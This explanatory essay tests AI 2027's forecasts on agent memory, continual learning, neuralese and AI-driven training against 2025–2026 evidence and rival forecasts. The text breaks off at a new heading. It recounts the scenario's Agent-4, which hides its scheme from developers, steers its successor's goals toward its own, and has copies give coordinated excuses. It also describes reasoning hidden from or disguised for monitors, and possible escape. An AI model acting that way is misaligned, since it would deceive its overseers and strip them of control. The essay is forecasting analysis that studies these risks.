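# AI 2027's predictions about memory, continual learning, latent reasoning and AI-driven training, checked against 2025 and 2026

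## How an AI system could keep a goal over time

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it builds a line of AI models from Agent-1 to Agent-5 and hands them more and more of its research. Training gives Agent-4 goals that nobody at OpenBrain intended. In the darker of the two endings, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and people lose control of events within months.

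For that plot to work, Agent-4 has to pursue the same goals in October as in September, across 300,000 copies running at once, and some version of those goals has to survive its replacement by Agent-5. *Goal continuity* is the persistence of the same goal in an AI system across steps of a task, separate sessions, parallel copies or successive models. A system can have one kind without another. In the story, individual copies of Agent-4 have no drive to preserve themselves, because OpenBrain shuts copies down all the time, but the collective they form tries to preserve itself and expand its influence.

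Four technical changes make it possible for OpenBrain's models to keep a goal over time: long-term memory, weights that keep changing, reasoning in hidden vectors, and AI systems that train their successors. AI 2027 places most of these changes in 2027 and presents them mainly as ways to make the models more capable. Any effect they have on whether goals persist is largely a by-product.

Suppose a laboratory sets an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and act over many steps, to work for a month on whether a cheap additive makes a certain battery last longer. The agent has to read papers, run simulations, investigate odd results and write a report. A month is long but plausible. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes a run in which Claude, the company's language model, worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem.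 People commented on priorities now and then but wrote no mathematics, according to Anthropic's technical report on the run.

Here, a goal is an outcome that a system's choices keep favouring as circumstances change. (In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers suspect that talk of an AI's "true goals" is far too simple, but they have no better account.) Two different goals could last through the battery project. The first is the one the laboratory assigned, which is to find out whether the additive works. The second is one that training may have unintentionally given the agent, such as getting results that impress whoever reads the report. Agent-3 in *AI 2027* is in roughly this state, because it does what looks good to OpenBrain, which is not always what is good. The laboratory hopes its assigned goal will last, while *AI 2027* is about unintended goals.

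### An ordinary language model

A language model stores everything it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how each part of its neural network affects the next. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across roughly an internet's worth of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever led to high scores more likely.

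Nobody writes a goal into the weights at any of these stages, but *AI 2027* describes how one might still form. A model that clearly understands its task before starting will succeed more often, so training strengthens a "drive" to understand the task. Perhaps training also strengthens a drive to present results in the best light in the same way.

When training ends, developers usually freeze the weights, and every user gets the same ones. The forum post *Features that current AIs don’t have that future AIs will have* contrasts this with the human brain, which changes every second. A language model instead gets occasional large updates from data that a team has chosen. Between updates, only the text in its context window changes as it works.

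The model takes in that text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of around 100,000. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vector up through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). Each layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it:

$$x_{\ell} = x_{\ell-1} + f_{\ell}(x_{\ell-1})$$

Here $x_{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $f_{\ell}$ is what that layer computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In large models it can be tens of thousands of numbers wide, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless another layer removes it. An operation called attention copies information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into the current token's stream. After the last layer, the model gives a probability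 to every token in the vocabulary, a sampling step picks one, and the new token is added to the text. The next pass then starts from the first layer.

Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Later tokens can draw on what the layers computed for earlier tokens, but Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the output token. That token carries little information. By the arithmetic in *AI 2027*, a choice among 100,000 tokens carries $\log_2(100{,}000) \approx 16.6$ bits, about as much as one of the thousands of numbers in the residual stream. So a model that needs more sequential steps than its layers allow has to write out intermediate results and read them back.

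Developers use this by training models to write out a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning in text, before they answer. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so it shapes the chain indirectly, through what the chain contributes to that answer. A chain of T tokens gives the model T passes in sequence through all its layers, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains. In the same study, small transformers (the standard design for language models) solved one kind of algebra problem perfectly with a chain and fell to chance when the researchers erased it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable steps such as these. Long deliberation about a goal would therefore leave some text, but Korbak and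 colleagues warn that the text may look harmless and omit the incriminating part of the reasoning.

A model's *context window* is all the text it can draw on at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for developers, likens it to working memory, as distinct from the data the model trained on. The company's newer models have windows of a million tokens, and recall gets worse as the window fills. A month's project will not fit in a window that size; the Fermat run alone produced 13 million lines of proof. When the window is nearly full, Anthropic's software can replace the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, which the agent works from after that.

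The agent also loses its context when a session ends. *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, an article on the technology news site VentureBeat, quotes the company as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." On the second morning, the battery agent starts from the same weights and an empty context. It has no record of the question, the papers it read, or the simulation that gave a strange answer at the end of the first day. If the laboratory runs twenty copies, they share their weights but each has its own context, so the others don't have access to what one copy finds. When a new model replaces the old one, the weights change too.

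The agent's dispositions carry over because its weights stay the same. If training left it with a tendency to pursue impressive results, every copy has that tendency every day. But the agent has no way to add to these dispositions, so it cannot adopt a new aim one day and still have it the next.

### Four additions

*Agent memory* is information that an AI agent stores outside its weights and reads again later, as text or as vectors. The battery agent could end each day by writing a note on what it tried and what comes next, and the note's wording would carry its goal into the next session. If the laboratory asked whether the additive works but Tuesday's note reads "show that the additive works", Wednesday's session starts on a different task. Other copies of the agent can read the same note. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes such a store, made up of files.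 In AI 2027, OpenBrain's later models instead keep bundles of vectors, which people cannot simply read, and 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share one global memory bank.

*Continual learning* means updating a model's weights from new experience after it is deployed. OpenBrain does this to Agent-2 every day, using data produced by the previous day's version. In the battery project, a week of graded work would change the weights. The model would become better at simulations and, if the graders favored impressive results, more inclined to seek them. Deleting a file would not remove these changes, and every copy that loaded the new weights would have them.

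*Latent reasoning* is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in its internal vectors without writing it as text. *AI 2027* calls its version *neuralese*: the model feeds residual-stream vectors back into its own early layers, which passes more information between steps than a single token can. The battery agent could then weigh an awkward result against its aims over many steps, with no text for a supervisor to read. The vectors disappear when the session ends unless some memory stores them, so latent reasoning on its own would carry a goal through a long stretch of thought but not into the next session.

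*AI-driven training* is the use of AI systems to produce the data, tasks, grades, code or research that train the next model. Suppose that at the end of the month the laboratory trains a new model partly on the battery agent's transcripts and has the old agent grade the new model's reports. If the old agent gives higher marks to flattering reports, the new model learns to write them, even though no one intended to pass on that tendency. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 shapes its successor deliberately. It works out how to align Agent-5 to itself and hides this from OpenBrain.

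The four could also feed into one another. A model could store vectors from its latent reasoning in a shared memory, and a developer could train the next day's weights on its contents. *Features that current AIs don’t have that future AIs will have* describes copies of Claude exchanging so much, so fast, that they are effectively one global Claude. It would then make little sense to ask whether separate copies share a goal.

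### Having the mechanism and keeping the goal

Even if a developer has built one of these mechanisms, it may not preserve a goal. A store of notes can work as designed and still lose the project's purpose, as in the change from "whether" to "that." Nightly updates on battery data could strengthen an old tendency or erase it.

In *AI 2027*, later training destroys a goal that OpenBrain wanted to keep. OpenBrain first succeeds in training Agent-3 into the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. More training on long tasks then distorts what "honest" means to the model and turns what were only means into ends. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, and its own training changes the original character beyond recognition. But the story also raises the possibility that a model that has learned to look good to its trainers will keep its real goals through whatever training follows.

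Goals can also persist without any of the four mechanisms. A supervisor who pastes the same instruction into each new session gives the battery agent a stable assignment without memory, and frozen weights give it stable tendencies. So an agent that still pursues the same goal at the end of the month is only weak evidence about what preserved that goal. A better test would start from a known goal, run the agent through the mechanism, and then put it in a situation where that goal and the assigned task call for different actions. It would also need a comparison run with the same agent and weights, but with only the sentence stating the goal removed from the memory file. If the agent's reports still lean toward good news in that run, that sentence isn't the cause.

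## What AI 2027 predicted in April 2025, and for when

Kokotajlo and his co-authors made some numerical predictions, such as that the agents of mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks. Their predictions about memory, continual learning, latent reasoning and AI-driven training are less precise. Most describe something OpenBrain does in a given month, so checking them requires first deciding what a real company would have to do to match.

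The table lists the dated claims in *AI 2027*, each with a condition that would fulfil it. *AI 2027* doesn't state these conditions, so the last column is an interpretation of its wording. Its authors have added notes to the web version since April 2025, but the dates below are the same in the original and annotated versions.

| Mechanism | Claim in brief | Date in the story | What would count as fulfilment |
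|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning (weak form) | Developers "frequently" update models with more data or partial retraining | Late 2025 | A leading company issues several retrained versions of a model between major new ones |
| AI-driven training | OpenBrain uses AIs to teach Agent-1 its written rules | Late 2025 | A leading company's model learns its rules partly from data or grades that another AI produced |
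| Continual learning | Agent-2's weights change daily, through training on data from the previous day's version | January 2027 | A leading company updates a model's weights about once a day while people are already using it |
| AI-driven training | Agent-2 copies fill three datacenters making training data, and two more update the weights | March 2027 | A leading company spends more computing power on making training data with its models than on updating weights |
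| Latent reasoning | Agent-3 has neuralese in addition to its written chain of thought | March 2027 | A leading company's best model does long stretches of reasoning by passing vectors back to its early layers |
| Agent memory | Agent-3's long-term memory consists of vectors, and agents share some of the banks | March 2027 | Agents store vectors in one session and read them in another, and several agents use the same store |
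| AI-driven training | Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) works on tasks that are hard to verify | March 2027 | Repeated rounds improve work that has no checkable answer, and independent people confirm the gain |
| Continual learning | Near-continuous reinforcement learning takes the place of new giant training runs | June 2027 | A leading company forgoes a giant run and keeps training the model it has |
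| AI-driven training | Agent-3 helps to align Agent-4 | April to September 2027 | A model does a large share of the work of testing, grading and correcting its successor |
| AI-driven training | Agent-4 gives Agent-5 a goal that serves Agent-4 | November 2027 | A model steers its successor's goals toward its own, against its developers' wishes, and the successor acts on them |
| Agent memory | 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a global memory bank | November 2027 | All the copies of a model at work in a company read from and write to one store |

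Nine of the eleven claims fall in 2027, and they depend on one another. Agent-1 helps to train Agent-2, and thousands of Agent-2 copies then help OpenBrain find neuralese and the improved form of IDA. Agent-3 does much of the research behind Agent-4, which designs Agent-5. If AI systems speed up research less than AI 2027 predicted, neuralese will probably arrive late, and so will Agent-4 and Agent-5, so several missed dates in 2027 could have a single cause.

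### From frequent updates to daily ones

AI 2027 makes the modest claim that by late 2025 it is "a bit of a misnomer" to say that a model has finished training, because OpenBrain keeps issuing new versions. A footnote gives two examples. If a model is much better at Python than at obscure programming languages, OpenBrain generates practice data in those languages and trains the model on it. OpenBrain also designs a curriculum to teach the model to use Slack, the workplace chat program. In both examples, people choose something to improve and train the model on it, rather than the model learning from its own daily work.

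The authors never said how often "frequently" was. When they graded their 2025 predictions in early 2026, a reader commented that the line had sounded like continual learning, with OpenBrain retraining the model every day or week on new internet content. The reader graded the prediction B or B-minus but allowed that this might be a misreading. One of the authors replied that the scenario has continual learning happening in early 2027, so it is wrong to treat it as a prediction for the end of 2025. The reply appears to be Kokotajlo's, since the next question in the thread opens with "Hi Daniel". The April 2025 text supports this explanation, which would otherwise be suspect because it came after the deadline. The footnote describes ordinary patching, and the daily updates start only with Agent-2.

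AI 2027 describes Agent-2 as "effectively" an online learner. OpenBrain trains it almost continuously by reinforcement learning on a growing set of video games, coding challenges and research tasks, all of which OpenBrain sets. The word "effectively" matters because continual learning in the full sense would include learning from a conversation with a researcher or from an experiment that failed on the job, and the passage doesn't describe Agent-2 doing either. But OpenBrain's researchers are already managing teams of Agent-2 copies while the weights change. A company that ran one very long training job on a model nobody was using yet would match the sentence about daily weights but not this part of the prediction.

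In AI 2027's scenario for June 2027, computing power is OpenBrain's bottleneck because AI systems are speeding up its algorithmic research enormously while its stock of chips grows only at the normal rate. OpenBrain therefore decides against new giant training runs and keeps training its existing models with reinforcement learning.

It is unclear how long the June policy lasts. In a footnote to the September chapter, OpenBrain scales up a new architecture for Agent-4 and trains it for about three weeks on a large part of its computers. That is hard to reconcile with the statement elsewhere in *AI 2027* that Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3. If Agent-4 starts from Agent-3's weights, it inherits Agent-3's dispositions directly, but if OpenBrain trains a new architecture from scratch, Agent-4 has to acquire those dispositions through the training data and the grading.

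### Agent-3's new abilities

In AI 2027, neuralese augments Agent-3's written chain of thought, so a real model that did much of its reasoning in vectors and some in text would fulfil the prediction.

AI 2027 said that, as far as its authors knew, no leading company had put neuralese into its best models by April 2025, and it offered a guess as to why. In ordinary pretraining, the developer already has the whole text, so the model can practise predicting all of its words in parallel. With neuralese, the input at each word includes a vector that doesn't exist until the model has processed the previous word. The model therefore has to go through the text one word at a time, which leaves expensive hardware underused. AI 2027 conjectured that the gains in post-training, the stages after pretraining, were limited, partly because post-training was still a small share of training overall. It forecast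 that by April 2027 improved techniques and a larger share of post-training would make the trade-off look much better. Both trends can be observed before then. The story places the breakthrough in March, but the one-month difference probably means nothing.

In AI 2027, text notes are already an old form of memory, and Agent-3 uses vector banks. Some banks last for a single task, while others serve all the agents that a person or company uses, or all those doing one type of job, such as programming. A better notes file would not fulfil this prediction, however useful it was. People still have some control over the banks. In April 2027, OpenBrain's safety team can detach a copy's memory, wipe it, and ask the same question again in a different frame to see whether the answer changes.

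The claim about IDA is also narrow. AI 2027 noted that early versions of the loop had worked for years on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. It predicted that in March 2027 models would become good enough at judging subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, for the loop to improve them there too. More progress in competition mathematics would therefore not be evidence for the prediction.

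Testing this will be difficult, because a model that learns to please an AI grader also gets higher grades. AI 2027 seems to anticipate that danger. In one of Agent-3's training environments, a thousand copies work together on research challenges and are scored on how impressive their progress is. This could plausibly be the source of the battery agent's unwanted preference for impressive results.

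### Handing goals to a successor

OpenBrain's alignment plan for 2027 has three steps: get Agent-3 to adopt the company's written rules (its "Spec"), verify that this worked, and then use Agent-3 to align the next model. The verification is inconclusive, but by April the third step is under way. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade Agent-4 on its performance and conduct, and those grades feed back into its training. The Agent-3 copies make some effort to align Agent-4 to the Spec, but they fail because they can't reliably tell success from the appearance of it, and because the people in charge won't give up much performance for safety. AI 2027 therefore predicts both that a model will help align its successor and that the attempt will fail, so a real model that did this well would match the first prediction but contradict the second.

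The events around Agent-5 take three months. In September, Agent-4 plans to align Agent-5 to itself, and Agent-3 finds signs that something is wrong. In October a committee of company and government representatives meets. In the race ending it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs its successor. Agent-5 exists under the November heading, and OpenBrain puts it to work inside the company that month, so November 2027 is the fair date for the claim. (The story repeats the trick in 2029, when American and Chinese AIs jointly build a successor that inherits the goals of both.)

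The authors were unsure about the details of the scheme. They thought it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4. They didn't know how far out of its way it would have to go, and suggested it might not need to sabotage or lie very much. They also wrote that Agent-4 might try to escape instead, partly because aligning a successor could be hard for an AI.

The slowdown ending shows what happens when OpenBrain removes the mechanisms. The committee votes 6–4 the other way and locks the shared memory bank, so half a million copies of Agent-4 have to message one another in English. Researchers then isolate frozen versions from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its earlier work. The copies all give the same excuse, that the research is too complicated for people to follow, but they contradict one another under further questioning. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds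 Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 still has misaligned goals, but it can't do much plotting without someone noticing.

AI 2027 describes how these pieces would fit together, but it is not evidence about real systems. In the scenario, shared weights are enough to keep the copies hiding the same thing, shared memory lets them keep their accounts consistent, and neuralese prevents people from reading their reasoning.

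### What the authors allowed for

AI 2027 gives more explicit fallbacks for neuralese than for the other three mechanisms. If neuralese didn't arrive, models might learn to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English and hard for people to understand. Or companies might routinely train English chains of thought to look nice, and the AIs might become adept at passing messages that seem harmless to a monitor. Either outcome would be "functionally similar for our story". AI 2027 also allowed that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

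Together, the main claim and these alternatives cover almost every possible outcome, so if they all counted equally, the prediction could hardly fail. A claim that names a technique and a month is easier to prove wrong than a remark that something else is possible, so it should get more credit if it comes true. AI 2027 gave no probabilities for the alternatives, which makes that credit hard to measure. Suppose it had put 50% on neuralese, 30% on a substitute and 20% on readable English. If reasoning then stayed readable, AI 2027 would deserve less credit than a forecast that had put 60% on that outcome, even though both had mentioned it, but more than a forecast that had ruled it out.

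The substitutes would also fulfill only part of the prediction. An artificial language, or English that training has made to look nice, still passes through tokens, so it could hide a model's reasoning without widening the narrow channel between one step and the next. Either would support the authors' worry about oversight but not their claim about a more powerful way of thinking. Readable English doesn't count as a substitute, so if the leading models still reason that way in the middle of 2027, the main prediction will not have come true on time, though AI 2027 warned that it might not.

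### Why the story is set in 2027

In a November 2025 note, the authors explained that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the probability reaches 50%. The median can be later than the mode when a forecaster thinks a long delay is quite possible. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 16% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 49% to later years. Their mode is 2027 and their median is 2029, and they think it 77% likely that the event comes after 2027. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the story, was 2030.

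Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the team wrote a first version in early 2024, when 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median. His median had moved later by the time they published. The others still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, and shifting the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Mechanisms that arrive a year or two late would therefore miss the story's schedule but still be consistent with what the team believed.

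The scenario's details are even weaker predictions. Lifland told Filan that the team tried to write down what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as timelines and misalignment, but had to fill in many details that they considered individually improbable. For example, he recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the story's hypothesis about Agent-4's goals, in which it comes to pursue means such as knowledge and influence for their own sake. If a real model passed a quite different goal to its successor, that would still support the claim about goal continuity.

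AI 2027 also says its predictions are less certain after 2026. Its predictions through 2026 mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the scenario, AI systems begin to accelerate AI research in 2027, and the authors thought progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than predicted. The scenario takes eight months to get from Agent-3 to Agent-5. At a fifth of that speed it would take forty months, and Agent-5 would arrive in July 2030 even if Agent-3 arrived on time.

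Their method of writing each period by asking what would happen next may also have made the later dates too early. If a story has four steps, each of which takes three months with 70% probability and nine months otherwise, giving every step its most likely length makes the total one year, but the chance of that is only 24%. The most likely total is eighteen months, at 41%. But Lifland said that a separate forecast of takeoff speeds informed the spacing of the milestones, which may have corrected for some of this.

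### Six verdicts

A claim is *on schedule* if a leading company meets its condition in the period the story gives. For claims tied to a month, allowing a month either side seems fair, since AI 2027 gives both March and April for neuralese. A claim met sooner is *early*. A claim is *late* when the period has passed and there is good reason to think that no leading company has met the condition. Until then, an unmet claim is *not yet due*, even if it looks unlikely to be met. Throughout 2026, only the two claims for late 2025 can be late.

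*Arrived in another form* applies when a different technique does the same job as the predicted one. The verdict has to include which part of the job the new technique does, and artificial languages illustrate why.

The remaining verdict, *cannot be judged from public information*, may be common. In the story, only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 officials know everything Agent-2 can do. Agent-3 has neuralese from March 2027, but the public gets only a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, and not until July. An outsider who saw no neuralese in May 2027 would have wrongly called the prediction late. Calling a prediction late therefore requires more direct evidence than a company's silence, for example a statement from the company that its models still reason in text, or an outside measurement that suggests the same.

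## What other forecasts of 2024 to 2026 assumed

Other forecasters disagreed with AI 2027 about dates and about which of its mechanisms a very capable AI would need. The second disagreement affects how much a missed date matters. For example, a delay in continual learning matters little if notes and a long context window are enough for an AI to do most jobs, but otherwise it holds up a lot of other progress.

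### Memory as notes

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He extrapolated growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms, each at about half an order of magnitude (a factor of roughly 3.2) a year. Together they multiply effective computing power by about ten every year. He also included gains from "unhobbling", or removing the limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has.

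Lack of memory is one of those limits. The blog post *Situational Awareness Is the AI Acceleration Thesis in One Place* compares GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago, hasn't read the documents or the Slack history, and doesn't know what anyone prefers. A long context window, retrieval from stored files and better memory could fix that without changing the model's weights. So Aschenbrenner's AI colleague needs some form of memory, but not necessarily continual learning.

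Once an AI had absorbed all this, a company could copy it. *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2* lists this among the advantages of automated researchers over human ones. Every copy would start with the same notes, including the mistakes in them, but the copies could diverge later unless they shared a memory.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that notes would not be enough. After spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, he rated them "5/10". A model would start to suggest good paragraphs after he had rewritten several bad ones, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. He compared using notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and giving written advice to the next. He thought no student could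 play well just from reading the advice, however good it became.

Patel's evidence is one person's experience with the models of early 2025, and some of it is weaker than his saxophone analogy. He complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo an optimization they had worked out together because its summary omitted the reason for it. A better summary would have prevented that. Learning the saxophone from written notes is harder, but it also involves physical skill, which most office work doesn't. Editing video for a particular audience probably falls in between, since an editor can write down only some of what they have learned.

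Revenue is some evidence against Patel's argument. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey in which 421 people, many of whom expected rapid AI progress, made forecasts for 2025. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Businesses evidently found plenty of use for models that didn't learn on the job. But Patel had allowed that text summaries work better in software engineering than elsewhere, so the revenue would fit his argument if much of it came from programming.

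### When models will learn on the job

Patel would take an even bet that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. He would take the same bet that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, such an AI working as a video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

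This is a much higher standard than the daily weight updates that AI 2027 predicted for January 2027. Patel expected a "broken early version" of continual learning to come first, so daily updates could start on AI 2027's schedule and work badly without contradicting his 2032 date.

He put the date so late because he saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into current language models. Developers can use reinforcement learning to make a model better at a task, but they have to build a practice environment for each task, and nobody does that for every small part of a video editor's job. He thought it would be very hard for a model to build its own environments. A possible reply is that people also learn by noticing whether something went well and adjusting. On that view, models lag because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, and both abilities could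 improve gradually without a new kind of model.

People at Anthropic were more optimistic. According to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. He seems to have said this on an episode of the podcast No Priors in which more than a dozen guests, including him, made forecasts for that year.

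Douglas and Amodei can see unpublished results, so their view is worth more than an outsider's guess, but they also have a commercial interest in optimism. The larger problem is that "satisfying" could mean anything from useful daily updates to Patel's video editor. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, gave Transformer a stricter standard. To learn as people do, a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting what it knew. A model updated every night on data chosen by a company's staff could still fail the first two requirements.

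Other commentators thought AI didn't need a breakthrough in continual learning. The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that developers who kept scaling their systems would get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought language models would be transformational even if they never got continual learning.

In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still treated continual learning as something to come. He wrote that safety checks before release would mean less if a model's weights changed every day in response to millions of work sessions. He knew of little research on how to stop such a model from becoming deceptive, and he asked how a developer would keep users from planting malicious inclinations in it.

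Patel also expected AIs with different experiences to become less alike. In AI 2027, by contrast, daily training updates one set of weights that all copies of Agent-2 share. The outcome depends on whether developers update a separate set of weights for each customer or pool what all the copies learn, and Patel thought pooling might be technically harder. Without pooling, each customer's version could become more set in its own habits and keep the same goals across sessions, while its habits and goals diverged from those of other versions.

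### Reasoning in text or in vectors

Aschenbrenner also thought that models needed more time to think. *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a set of notes on an interview with him, describes GPT-4 as having to say the first thing that came to mind. Written reasoning partly solved this within a year. In June 2025, Patel described how OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 broke problems down in text and corrected themselves when a line of thought was unproductive. The first large gains from longer reasoning didn't require neuralese, though this doesn't show that text is good enough for a month-long project.

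In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reply to AI 2027 on the forum LessWrong, Taylor Gordon Lunt predicted that language models would still reason in text at the end of 2027. He expected advances in memory, and expected AI to stay on task unsupervised for much longer, especially on simple, well-specified tasks. (Anthropic's 11-day Fermat run had a well-specified task, but not a simple one.) But he thought language models would plateau because their architecture was wrong for what he called deep thinking, the unconscious search that produces good jokes and scientific ideas.

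One of Lunt's two main complaints about the architecture was that it is too wide for its depth. GPT-3 has 96 layers but is 49,152 "neurons" across at its widest, and he suspected that this lets a model store many partial versions of a rule instead of learning it once. For example, it might store the rule that correlation isn't causation once for psychology and again for software tests. He offered no measurements for this and said his views rested on intuition from programming with these models.

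The other complaint is that information can't flow back from later layers to earlier ones. A model with 96 layers can take only about 96 steps before producing a token. Lunt's example is the Collatz problem, in which one repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and counts the steps needed to reach 1. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps, so the model can't give the count in a single pass unless it has memorized it.

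A chain of thought avoids this limit because the model can write down all 111 steps. Lunt considered this a poor substitute for recurrence, and compared it to having to stop thinking every ten seconds, write down one word and forget everything else. The comparison overstates the loss, because attention still gives the model access to what its layers computed for earlier tokens.

Lunt thought neuralese would help but would still lose information unless the vectors were about as large as the model's entire intermediate state. He preferred a model with a persistent state, though he noted that recurrent models are hard to train and expensive to run because the work is difficult to do in parallel. AI 2027 gave much the same reason for the absence of neuralese in 2025. It agrees with Lunt that text is a bottleneck, but they disagree about how soon removing it will be worth the cost.

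*When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, opened in June 2025 and concerns release to the public. In August 2025, the median forecast was 19 June 2027, with a quarter of the probability before mid-September 2026 and a tenth after the start of 2030, based on 13 forecasters. The median moved to 2 October 2027 by early November, with 47 forecasters, and to 1 December 2027 later that month, with 49.

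The August median was close to July 2027, when OpenBrain publicly releases a smaller version of Agent-3 in the AI 2027 scenario. This match isn't independent support for the scenario, because the question uses AI 2027's own word and probably attracted its readers. The median later moved by more than five months, but that doesn't show much about changing opinion, because most of the forecasters were new and a few people can shift the median of such a small group.

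The question also doesn't exactly match AI 2027's claim. Read literally, its title would include a small research model that anyone could download, but AI 2027's claim is about a leading company's best model. A company could also use neuralese internally for months, as OpenBrain does, without affecting the answer.

### How much AI will speed up AI research

Aschenbrenner expected automated research to lead from AGI to superintelligence. Hundreds of millions of AGIs would compress a decade of algorithmic progress, more than five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. That is at least ten times the usual rate he assumed, half an order of magnitude a year.

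*Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2* lists bottlenecks that Leopold Aschenbrenner considered, including limited computing power for experiments and the possibility that the hardest part of the work limits the overall pace. For example, if AIs did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would go ten times faster. If 20% took as long as before, it would go five times faster.

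Lunt predicted that AI would not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027, and objected to how AI 2027 estimated the speed-up from AI. Its takeoff forecast estimated that people would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, but that AI would make the work 25 times faster, so it would take about nine months. If the work were only 2.5 times faster, it would take more than seven years. Lunt thought the choice between these figures rested on intuition. He said his own predictions did too, so his objection is a reason for wider uncertainty but not for confidence that the speed-up will be small.

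### Disagreements that evidence can settle

None of the main dates has passed as of October 2026. Douglas's falls due first.

| Forecast | Role of the mechanisms | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Memory and long reasoning are necessary for an AI colleague, and automated research for a decade of progress in a year | End of 2027 for AGI, which he called plausible and not certain |
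| Patel | Continual learning is necessary for whole jobs, while long context and summaries help | Even odds by 2028 for taxes and by 2032 for learning like a person |
| Lunt | A new architecture is necessary for deep thinking, while written reasoning, memory and neuralese help | End of 2027 |
| Douglas, in Transformer | Continual learning is solved, with no stated view on whether other progress needs it | End of 2026 |
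| Metaculus | Neuralese appears in a public model, with no view on what it is needed for | Median of 1 December 2027 |

To test whether notes can replace weight updates, a company could give two copies of a model the same video-editing job for six months. Both would keep notes, but only one would have its weights updated from its work. A reviewer who didn't know which was which would compare their editing at the start and the end. Patel's argument implies that the copy with frozen weights would stop improving well short of a human editor. If it kept pace with the other copy, Aschenbrenner's new hire would need only better notes. The job should not be programming, because Patel already expects notes to work fairly well there.

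A reliable account of how the leading models reason at the end of 2027 would be enough to settle the dispute over neuralese. Lunt's prediction will be wrong if neuralese has replaced written reasoning by then, and AI 2027's main claim will be wrong if none of the leading models uses it.

Whether faster AI research or good continual learning comes first could settle a third dispute. In AI 2027, AI systems speed up research while their own continual learning is still crude, and the faster research then improves it. Patel's 2032 date makes sense if progress continues at roughly its usual rate. If algorithmic progress becomes several times faster while models still depend on notes between sessions, his date is probably too late, and at least AI research could speed up without better continual learning. The amount of code that AI writes wouldn't settle this, because a company can produce far more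 code without making discoveries any faster.

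## Agent memory in 2025 and 2026

Aschenbrenner and Patel disagreed about whether notes are enough. Nearly all the memory that developers are known to have shipped in 2025 and 2026 is text, so they have tested this in practice.

### From chat memory to shared stores

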